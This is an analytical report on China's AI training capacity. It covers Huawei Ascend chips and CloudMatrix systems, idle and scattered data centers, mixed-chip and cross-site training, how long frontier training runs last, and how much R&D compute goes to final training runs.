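Neither the leak nor DeepSeek's public statements show that the company pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips. Reuters reported only that it used them for some of the training. That may well mean post-training, much of which resembles inference because the model is generating answers. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for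 China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) calls this a leap for China but adds that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, which is much more complex than inference.

### Connecting 384 chips with light

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by linking more of them closely together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but carry fast signals only over short distances. Huawei uses copper within each rack and optical fiber between racks.

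Each CloudMatrix chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to any other chip in the system, even when all 384 are sending at once. A GPU in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack but only 100 to a chip in another rack. Huawei's links are therefore slower for groups of up to 72 chips but faster for groups of 73 to 384. Having fast links across more chips helps with mixture-of-experts models, because a developer can spread the experts over many chips without sending data through the slower network outside the system.

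Together the 384 chips have a peak speed of about 289 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, based on Blablová and Rahman's figure for the 910C. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200s peaks at 162 quadrillion. The Huawei system's peak speed is thus nearly 80% higher, although each of its chips is only a third as fast.

Huawei's CloudMatrix system needs about a third more power than Nvidia's H200s for the same computing capacity. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 42 CloudMatrix systems, with about 16,000 chips, would use 23 megawatts. That is nearly 550 kilowatts per system, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An H200 needs as much with its share of the network, but a 910C has only 76% of the H200's peak speed. The difference from Nvidia's current chips is larger, since a B200 does about 60% more arithmetic per watt than an H100. CloudMatrix's extra switches and optical parts also take up floor space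 and fail more often than a single rack's cables.

This makes more sense in mainland China, where electricity is plentiful and good chips are scarce, than in Memphis or Hong Kong. Huawei plans a larger system of 8,192 chips, due at the end of 2026. A system that size can't connect every pair of chips at full speed. Data between distant chips will pass through several shared links, and developers will again need good software to keep the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips.

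### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its IT power at 170 megawatts. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 50% more than an actual H100 uses with its network equipment. Epoch AI believes the site uses a mixture of 910B and 910C chips.

Horinger's current capacity is a little over 5% of Colossus 2's. The 7% figure in Epoch AI's publications list matches the 104,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects at Horinger around 22 December, when another building should open.

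If Huawei could use the whole site for one run at 30% utilization, matching Grok 4 would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.30) ≈ 21 million seconds, or eight months

This is close to nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. The site's buildings are in separate zones, so a single run would also need fast links between them.

Horinger provides some of the best evidence on how quickly a Chinese company can build. The first building was running 20 months after workers began clearing the land in October 2023, which is no faster than Google's site in Midlothian, Texas. Huawei's buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Capacity can still rise suddenly when several buildings are under way at once. Between May and August 2026, it nearly doubled this way, from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

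### Why Nvidia chips are quicker to put to use

A Chinese company that gets H200s can reuse most of its existing code and repair methods, as ByteDance could. If it got Ascend chips with the same total speed instead, it would first have to convert and check its software, then look for new faults on the full cluster. It could do some of this before delivery, but most companies have little reason to while they can still train on Nvidia chips. Software could then replace the building as the longest unfinished preparation in the earlier formula for the absorption lag.

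No developer has published how long a complete switch took. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train on Ascend in the first half of 2025 and now plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for V5 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). The first attempt and a full training run would then be about two years apart, but the work requires less time than that, because DeepSeek spent much of the period training on Nvidia chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to unnamed industry sources quoted by the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily*.

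Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s by peak speed. On that measure, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. They would probably count for more than that in training in the first year, because the companies waiting for them already have the software, and because about half of Huawei's chips will be 950PRs, which it designed mainly for one stage of inference.

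### Whether forced migration will close the gap

Every developer that trains on Ascend makes it easier for the next one. Nvidia spent years improving CUDA with leading AI companies, which pushed its chips hard and found the weak points. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit from the same process. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to improve the software, and many publish their methods. Xing 4, for example, combines an attention mechanism from DeepSeek with a refinement that *TeleChat to Xing4* credits partly to Z.ai, another Chinese developer.

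Experience has already helped China Telecom. It reported training TeleChat3 in December 2025 and released the first large Xing 4 model eleven months later, using the same kind of hardware and the same framework. It also made training 16% faster by finding ways to avoid pipeline parallelism, one of its earlier methods of dividing the model. Inference software is improving too. Huawei has contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

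Progress on inference helps less with training, and the leading companies still prefer Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Beijing may unintentionally prolong that preference by telling companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. This suits the companies in the short term but deprives CANN of the large training runs that would improve it most. The guidance covers limited numbers of chips, so companies that can't get enough H200s will still have to train on Ascend.

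New hardware will also make some of the work obsolete. The 950 series has different number formats and less computing silicon than the 910C, and the 8,192-chip system needs a different way of placing work on its chips. Huawei has brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Better chips will arrive sooner, but engineers will have less time to tune their software for each one. Huawei admits that it cannot make enough of these chips to meet demand.

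Even if CANN becomes as good as CUDA, Chinese companies won't necessarily become slower at using Nvidia chips. A company that keeps some Nvidia clusters will keep its CUDA code up to date. One that trained only on Ascend for several years would have to port its newest kernels and methods to CUDA, but with mature tools and many experienced engineers available. Forcing companies onto Ascend is therefore likely to shorten the delay in using Ascend chips more than it lengthens the delay in using Nvidia's. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend in 2027 without a long interruption, that will be the best sign yet that a leading developer outside Huawei can make the switch.

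## China's mixed fleets and scattered computing centers

A country with many AI chips may still be unable to use them for one large training run if the chips are spread across small, distant centers or come from makers whose products don't work together. China has both problems. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were operating by early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. Up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, according to Chinese news reports cited in AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025).

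### Why the centers stood idle

Many owners hoped to lease whole clusters for pre-training, a business that 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) call "compute real estate" in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. One contract could fill a center for three years. Most of these customers disappeared after DeepSeek let anyone download its V3 and R1 models, because few companies still saw a reason to pre-train their own. Demand moved to inference and to adapting existing models, a job that might take a few dozen chips for three days. DeepSeek can't be the only cause, though, because *Tech war* (The Star, 2024) reports that experts were already warning of a glut in October 2024.

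Small centers had little chance of attracting the remaining developers. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, pre-training a large model requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while centers with hundreds of petaflops are suitable for inference and smaller models. One petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of one H100. If all 150 operating centers had 300 petaflops each and 80% of that was idle, the spare capacity would equal about 36,000 H100s, less than a third of the capacity of Alibaba's site at Zhangbei. Some centers are larger, so this is only an illustration.

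Many owners also chose remote places with cheap land and electricity. TechSpot reports that facilities designed for training often respond too slowly for inference. Distance explains only part of this delay. A signal can travel 2,000 km through optical fiber and back in about 20 milliseconds, while a reasoning model may take many seconds to answer. Slow or congested networks and inexperienced staff probably matter more. Chinese media investigations found that operators lacked the skills for complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*.

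The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, and some owners shut their centers rather than run them at a loss. Others offered computing cheaply to local companies, and Sixth Tone reports that a center in Zhengzhou gave such companies free vouchers.

In July 2025, many of China's computing centers were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity, according to TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market*. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the state planner was reviewing the whole sector and that the government wanted a national cloud service to sell the surplus capacity. That November, CAICT still found large differences in use between centers, and those led by local governments were among the ones that needed to improve.

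The most recent evidence comes from Fang Lei, chairman of a company that sells computing by the amount used. He said in June 2026 that high-end computing was scarce, but that most customers other than model developers struggled to use more than 20% of their GPU capacity for any single purpose. 王 and 杨 (2026), in *九章云极董事长方磊：从一度电到“一度算力”寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, quote him comparing this to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. His figure covers chips that customers have already rented, while the 80% covered newly built capacity, so comparing them doesn't show whether the surplus has shrunk. Together they do suggest that empty centers and a shortage of good chips can coexist.

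### What goes wrong when chips differ

Pooling these centers would often mean using several kinds of chip in one training run. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* lists differences in hardware as a main obstacle to the government's plan, along with network delay. Export controls have made the best Nvidia chips scarce, Chinese manufacturers sell many different designs, and local construction projects have scattered both Nvidia and Chinese chips across the country.

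The chips differ in speed and memory, and the faster ones do not always have more memory. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, mentions one chip that performs 182 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 96 gigabytes of memory, and another that performs 512 trillion but has only 32 gigabytes. In the study's tests with a 100-billion-parameter model, the type with the highest peak speed processed 99.5 tokens per second per chip. Another type, with less than two-thirds of that peak speed but twice the memory, processed 143.7. The faster type kept running out of its own memory and had to move data to the server's ordinary memory.

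Chip makers' communication libraries, such as Nvidia's NCCL and Huawei's HCCL, can't exchange data with each other. Engineers can instead copy data through the servers' ordinary processors, but this is slow. Tang and colleagues wrote a library that sends data directly between different chips, which reduces the delay to about a tenth on average. The benefit to a large training run was smaller, since each step took only 10% longer without direct transfers.

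Number formats can also differ. If only some of the chips support 8-bit training, the developer has to use the slower 16-bit format throughout or manage two formats in one run. Even with the same format, chips round differently. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each type of chip and compared its loss with the same model's loss on Nvidia A100s. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within their limit of 1.5%, but a 300-step run is too short to rule out errors that build up over months.

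### How to divide the work

Suppose a model has 60 layers and a developer splits them between two groups of chips. The fast group needs 1 millisecond per layer for each batch of text, and the slow group needs 2. The groups work like an assembly line, with the fast group starting on the next batch while the slow group handles the current one. The overall speed is therefore limited by whichever group takes longer to process its share of the layers.

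| Layers on fast and slow chips | Time of fast group | Time of slow group | Share of total speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 30 ms | 60 ms | 67% |
| 40 and 20 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 100% |
| 32 and 28 | 32 ms | 56 ms | 71% |

When the layers are split equally, the fast chips wait half of the time. The fast group alone could process all 60 layers in the same 60 milliseconds, so the slow chips add nothing. Splitting the layers in proportion to speed removes the waiting, apart from short gaps while the line fills and empties at each step. If the fast chips have only enough memory for 32 layers, most of the gain disappears (last row).

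Tang and colleagues use this kind of division, with only one type of chip in each stage. The difficult joint operations, such as combining gradients, therefore stay within one manufacturer's hardware, and different types only pass results between stages. A program measures how fast each type processes a layer, then searches for the best number of layers and chips per stage. In a test with 1,408 chips of two types, each step took 26% longer when the layers were divided equally than under the program's plan.

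### Experiments with mixed chips

To measure the cost of mixing, Tang and colleagues first trained the 100-billion-parameter model separately on 256 chips of each type. They then combined the types and compared the speed with the total for the separate clusters:

| Chips in the combined run | Same batch size as one separate cluster | Batch enlarged in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips of three types | 90% | 109% |
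| 1,024 chips of four types | 77% | 104% |

A result above 100% is possible because different chips suit different parts of the model. Early stages need more memory, so the program assigns them to chips with plenty of it. Chips with less memory run the later stages, where they no longer have to save space by repeating calculations.

Neither column isolates the effect of mixing. A larger batch keeps the assembly line full for longer, which would help identical chips too, and 1,024 identical chips would also lose some efficiency with the small batch of 2 million tokens. The larger batch of 8 million tokens is realistic for a big run, since Llama 3 used up to 16 million. The combined cluster, with four times as many chips, was 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast as 256 chips of the best type alone. The study's largest test used 2,432 chips of two types, far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

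Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, used mixed hardware to train complete models. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ant trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of hardware. The model has 290 billion parameters and uses 28.8 billion of them for each token, so the training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Ant describes moving the training from one platform to another, which is easier than making different chips work together at every step and lets a run continue on whatever cluster is free.

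Moving between platforms was still difficult. Ant's engineers checked the basic calculations on each platform before they began, but the model's loss still followed a different course after a move. They had to compare every part of the software and correct errors in how it divided calculations, exchanged data and computed gradients. Afterwards, versions of Ling-Plus trained on two kinds of chip scored nearly the same on most tests, including 82.3% and 82.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

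Ant estimates that cheaper hardware cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by 20%, from 6.35 million yuan to 5.08 million. Only one of its four cheaper chips offers more peak speed per yuan than its most expensive chip, so that cheaper chip probably accounts for most of the saving. At equal utilization, it would have saved 32%. The smaller estimated saving suggests that Ant used a smaller share of the cheaper hardware's peak speed.

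### Training across distant sites

A developer that wants to train one model across several sites has to choose what to send between them. If each site trains its own copy of the model, the sites must combine their gradients at every step. For a 100-billion-parameter model, 16-bit gradients take up about 200 gigabytes, which would take 32 seconds to send over a 50-gigabit-per-second connection. A large cluster may finish the rest of the step in less time.

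This synchronous method can work well with fast links and careful software, as Google showed when it trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers. China Telecom and Huawei tested it on 1,024 GPUs in two centers 120 km apart. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* that they limited the performance loss to 3%. Their system controls how much each server sends and prioritizes the most urgent data.

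Another approach is to exchange updates rarely. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes, update the shared model and resume training from it. Suppose a step takes 16 seconds and exchanging 200 gigabytes between sites takes 32 seconds. Exchanging every 500 steps adds only 0.4% to the training time, compared with 200% for exchanging after every step.

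However, the model copies diverge between exchanges because each learns from different text, and averaging them may produce a worse model than synchronous training on the same data. Each site also needs enough chips to hold a complete copy, which rules out the smallest centers for a very large model.

Ant uses a related method, EDiT, which can synchronize after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps. Faster chips complete more steps before each exchange, so the method suits sites with different hardware. EDiT also ignores updates from a site whose results look abnormal. Ant calculates that EDiT could make training up to 66% faster than the usual method when some machines are persistently slow.

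### The claim of 98% efficiency

China's Future Network Test Facility connects 40 cities with more than 55,000 km of optical links. When it passed its official inspection in December 2025, project leader Liu Yunjie said that computing pooled across 2,000 km could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. 金 (2025), in *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运*, also reports his example of a model with over 100 billion parameters that needs more than 500,000 training steps of about 16 seconds each, or at least 93 days in total. Without reserved network capacity, competing traffic would add over 20 seconds to each step and nearly four months to the run.

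金 doesn't describe the test behind the 98%. It is probably one in the white paper by 周 and colleagues, which gives the same figure for the same distance and comes from the same group of researchers. They trained a 101-billion-parameter model on 24 of Nvidia's H20 chips, first at one site and then at two sites connected by 2,000 km of fiber:

| Conditions | Time per step | Speed compared with one site |
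|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 s | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 s | 89% |
| Two sites, sending data while computing | 64.4 s | 94% |
| Two sites, competing traffic | 171.1 s | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, reserved capacity | 70.2 s | 86% |
| One site, larger batch | 210.4 s | 100% |
| Two sites, larger batch | 214.8 s | 98% |

The tests are good evidence for reserving network capacity. The 98% figure depends on the larger batch, which made each step more than three times as long while the delay from distance stayed at a few seconds.

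A frontier cluster has much less time to hide that delay. The researchers split the model's layers between the sites, so the link carried the output of one group of layers. By a rough estimate, that was 17 gigabytes in each direction during a 215-second step, or 0.6 gigabits per second. Llama 3's main run processed a batch of 16 million tokens about every six seconds. Splitting its layers between two sites would have meant sending

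16 million tokens × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 524 gigabytes

each way in those six seconds, or about 700 gigabits per second. That is over a thousand times the traffic in the test and 14 times the capacity of the 50-gigabit channel that Liu's team used to demonstrate the facility. Optical fiber can carry that much, but someone has to install the equipment and reserve it for months.

The 98% figure is therefore believable for a small run but is weak evidence about a frontier-scale one. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes the facility as infrastructure for testing new network designs, and 周 and colleagues aim their system at companies that adapt smaller models. They expect developers of large general models to use no more than three sites, all in the same city and with the same chips. Such a developer might even move its servers closer together.

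A shared run is also harder to sustain when the sites have different owners. In one of the white paper's tests, a job failed because another user took the GPUs at one site just before it could start there. It ran only after the system took the GPUs back from lower-priority work. If a more urgent job displaces part of a shared run, every other site has to stop too, so a run that lasts months would need a firm commitment from each owner.

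### Giving each type of chip its own job

A company with mixed hardware can avoid most of these difficulties by using only one kind of chip for each job. It can use its best-matched cluster for the main training run and the other chips to serve users, filter training data, test finished models, run small experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a company has 10,000 fast chips and 10,000 that are half as fast. A run that takes 90 days on the fast chips would benefit from the slow ones as follows:

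| Share of the combined speed achieved | Length of the run | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 90 days | none |
| 77% | 78 days | 12 days |
| 95% | 63 days | 27 days |

The middle row uses the lower result for four types of chip in the H2 study. The last row is close to what 周 and colleagues achieved when they added four Chinese BI150 cards to their 24 H20s. Even then, mixing would delay the model if the engineers needed more than 27 extra days to make the chips work together. The slow chips also couldn't be used for anything else during the run.

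Separate jobs are therefore usually better for a company with plenty of other work, such as a large Chinese internet company with many users. Mixing makes more sense if the slower chips would otherwise stand idle and the company has too few of any one type to finish the run in a reasonable time. The case for mixing is also stronger if the company expects to use the same combination for several runs, because it can reuse the software.

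Small local centers can contribute in the same way, by adapting models for nearby companies or running finished ones. This frees chips in large clusters for pre-training, but only those that were previously adapting or running models.

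## How long training runs last and what must precede them

The earlier estimates are based on 90-day training runs, but frontier runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 per year among 38 language models released after 2020, each of which was among the five largest by compute when it came out. Epoch estimates that the longest run worth doing is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects the trend to reach that limit around May 2027.

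Extending the trend to December 2026 gives runs of about seven and a half months, but the largest runs are probably much shorter. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says outside estimates for them are three to four months, and DeepSeek-V3 took about two. The growth in run length may therefore have stalled, though developers seldom publish durations. If it has, developers need more chips to keep training compute growing fivefold a year. A cluster's total speed then has to grow fivefold a year too, instead of the roughly 3.6-fold that is enough when runs lengthen 1.4 times a year.

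### Why a longer run can produce a worse model

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date *T*. It can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. Once it starts, it keeps the same chips and training method. If efficiency grows at a rate *g*, a run that starts at time *S* achieves

effective compute ∝ e^(*g* × *S*) × (*T* − *S*)

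where effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra FLOP. Waiting one more day raises the first factor by a share *g* (measured per day) and cuts the second by a share 1/(*T* − *S*). The best starting date is the one at which the two are equal, so

best length = *T* − *S* = 1/*g*

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived this rule. Epoch AI now applies it with algorithms that become 3 times as efficient each year and chips that deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar:

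*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

1/*g* ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

A company that has just received H200s after a long wait can't expect better chips soon, so waiting brings only better algorithms. For that company, the limit becomes 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months.

The table compares runs of different lengths that end on the same date, as a share of the best possible result:

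| Length of run | Chips and algorithms both improve | Only algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 57% |
| 6 months | 94% | 86% |
| 9 months | 100% | 98% |
| 12 months | 94% | 100% |
| 18 months | 70% | 86% |

Small departures from the best length make little difference. A company with a fixed stock of chips that trains for six months instead of 11 still gets 86% of the maximum, and it can use the cluster for other work in the five months before the run.

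The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists estimates including 2.5 times for image recognition, 2.7 for pre-training and 3.2 for running finished models, so the figure of 3 still looks reasonable. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, when gains from post-training and better data are included. The lowest of these estimates, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size constant. The highest, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, covers only the compute needed to match what another model can already do.

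| Estimate | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Longest useful run on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 26 months |
| Epoch AI, for its 8.6-month limit | 3 times | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | 10 times | 5 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 3 months |

A company that is catching up may be closer to the bottom of the table than a leader is, because it can adopt methods that others have already worked out. But MIRI's figure is only a rough guide, because it averages over several levels of capability using subjective weights.

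The rule also changes if a developer can add chips during a run. A May 2026 update to Sevilla and colleagues' article added a case in which a developer's budget grows and it buys more chips as the money arrives. With the article's original growth rates, this raises the limit from 6.5 to 10.2 months. A Chinese company that receives H200s in batches can therefore start earlier if its software can add them during the run. Companies that rent chips have the opposite incentive, because they pay only for the time they use. They can wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent many chips for a short run.

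### Whether developers behave this way

A 2023 mentorship project pairing Harvard students with Epoch AI researchers tested the theory on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, according to the resulting forum post, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*. This exceeded the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, but not the other versions, which allowed nine months or more.

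The theory was much worse at explaining how developers chose the length of a run. It assumes they use the best chips they can buy, but the average run used a GPU model that was two and a half years old and provided about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Longer runs also got more computing per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training for longer. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said progress in chips and algorithms was too hard to predict to plan around.

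Part of the problem with the theory is that chips improve in jumps. A new generation comes out every one to two years, so a developer that waits a few months usually gets nothing better. The theory also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, although the owner can reuse them afterwards. In a reply to the post, an Epoch AI researcher accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

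The rule therefore works as an upper limit but not as a prediction. The objection about jumps in hardware matters less to a company whose chips will stay the same. The value of the chips for other work matters more, because a company that has been short of chips has many other uses for them. Such a company is unlikely to spend 11 months on its first run.

The assumption that the method stays fixed is also too strict. Readers commenting on *The longest training run* pointed out that a developer can restart from a checkpoint with improved software, as ByteDance does when it changes its code mid-run. This works for faster code and some changes to the training method, but a new model design usually means starting again.

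### What developers test first

Before the main run, a developer has to settle the model's design, the data and many settings. Researchers test options on small models and then check the best ones on larger models. For example, Magic, a startup that builds coding models, trained models at four sizes, labeled 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and measured each one's error on text kept out of the training data. It then fitted a curve to project the error of a still larger model (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026).

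In a single series where each run is ten times as large as the one before, the first three runs together use 11% as much compute as the fourth. The smaller runs add up to substantial compute because researchers repeat them for every idea they want to compare.

Projections from small runs can also be wrong. On private code, Magic's error fell by 0.024 bits per byte from the first size to the second, by 0.020 from the second to the third, and by only 0.008 from the third to the fourth. A developer projecting from the first three runs would probably have expected a larger drop in the fourth.

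Some methods look unimpressive until the model is large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. For the same result, the Transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that a method can hurt performance at small scale and still help at large scale.

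This is a particular problem for a company that has been short of chips. It may have rejected methods that would have helped in a large run, and it can't do the larger tests until the new chips are working. Those tests then add to the absorption lag, unless the company rents a cluster for them beforehand.

The best training settings also change with scale. One of these is the learning rate, which determines how much the software adjusts the model's parameters at each step. A rate that is too high may make the model's error suddenly shoot up and ruin the run, while one that is too low slows learning and wastes compute. The best rate depends on the model's size and how much text it processes per step, so researchers find it for several small models, work out the pattern, and test whether it holds for a bigger one.

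The data may matter more than the training recipe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-millionth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

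A company can do much of the data preparation while it waits for chips. Collecting text, removing duplicates and filtering out poor pages mostly require ordinary processors. Generating synthetic data with an AI model requires accelerators, but older or slower ones will do.

AI agents now carry out some of the small experiments. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a test in which 18 AI models tried, without human help, to improve the training of a small language model. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in just under nine days. Such agents save researchers time, but their experiments still need chips, so they may worsen a chip shortage.

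The last stage is a trial on the full cluster with the real model and data. It tests the training recipe together with the hardware.

### How much compute the final run gets

Developers rarely publish how long these preparations take, but some have disclosed what they spend on computing. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to do so when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

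| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. OpenAI spent more than three times as much on final runs as MiniMax spent on all its R&D computing.

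Final runs' shares of spending are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume a utilization and a price per chip-hour, and because about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be at least 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, since experiments often leave chips idle between jobs.

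These shares make a large difference to what a new stock of chips can do. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H200s for R&D all year, at 35% utilization:

| Share of the year's chip time for final runs | Equivalent time on the whole cluster | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | 35 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 82 days | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100% | 365 days | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

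If the company divided its compute in the same proportions as OpenAI, its final training runs in the first year would use about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4's training. An estimate that assumed it trained one model all year would be about ten times too high. A company determined to produce one large model quickly could put a larger share of its compute into final runs, especially if it already knew which methods to use.

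### Whether a follower can skip the experiments

Leading developers have already paid to find out what works, and some of that knowledge spreads. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and Chinese developers in particular publish many of their methods. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several companies released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

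A follower can also train on the answers of a stronger model, a practice often called distillation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. This might partly explain why MiniMax could devote a larger share of its computing to final runs. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

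The spending figures are evidence that a company trying to catch up can't skip most of the experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai were both well behind the leaders, yet both spent far more on other R&D than on final training runs, and Z.ai divided its spending between the two in about the same proportion as OpenAI. Their budgets were a small fraction of OpenAI's, so they had strong reason to copy instead of running experiments if that would have worked. Still, three companies are too few to settle the question, and some of their spending may have gone toward new ideas rather than checking old ones.

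Distillation has limits too. It transfers less capability to a much smaller model, and the distilled model may do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own systems for reinforcement learning, since a model learns to reason across many kinds of task largely through trial and error. The leaders can also keep their best models private, leaving followers less to copy.

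Published recipes are probably well behind the best private ones. Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. A company that copied V4 Pro's recipe could therefore save months of experiments but waste most of the compute from its new chips.

A follower can probably skip much of the search for new methods but still has to run tests on its own data, software and hardware. A recipe that DeepSeek tuned for one cluster may have the wrong settings for another. This favors companies that have trained several models, because they already have a tested recipe and need to check only what changes at the larger size.

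### One large run or many experiments

Suppose a company's 100,000 H200s are ready for use and it wants to divide the next 180 days equally between experiments and a large run. Each plan in the table gives the large run 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and release follows three weeks after pre-training:

| Plan | Recipe for the large run | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Large run first, then experiments | Existing | after about 111 days |
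| Experiments first, then the large run | Improved | after about 201 days |
| Half the chips on each throughout | Existing | after about 201 days |

The company could also skip the experiments and use all its chips on one 180-day run with the existing recipe. That run would use twice the compute of a 90-day run, so experimenting first gives a better model only if the recipe becomes more than twice as efficient in the first 90 days. If algorithms improve threefold a year across the industry, and the company can adopt those improvements at once, its recipe becomes 1.3 times as efficient in that time without any experiments, and its own experiments have to supply the remaining factor of 1.5.

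That is plausible for a company that has never been able to test its ideas at scale, but less likely for one that has already done so on rented chips.

There are good reasons to split the chips between experiments and a large run, even though that plan looks worst in the table. Experiments build on one another, and researchers need time to study each result before they plan the next experiment, so doubling the number of chips does not halve the time the experiments take. A large run needs fewer decisions once it is under way. Doing both at once keeps all the chips in use, lets the experiments improve the following model, and limits the damage if the large run fails. A company can also use some of the chips for reinforcement learning, which produces results in shorter cycles.

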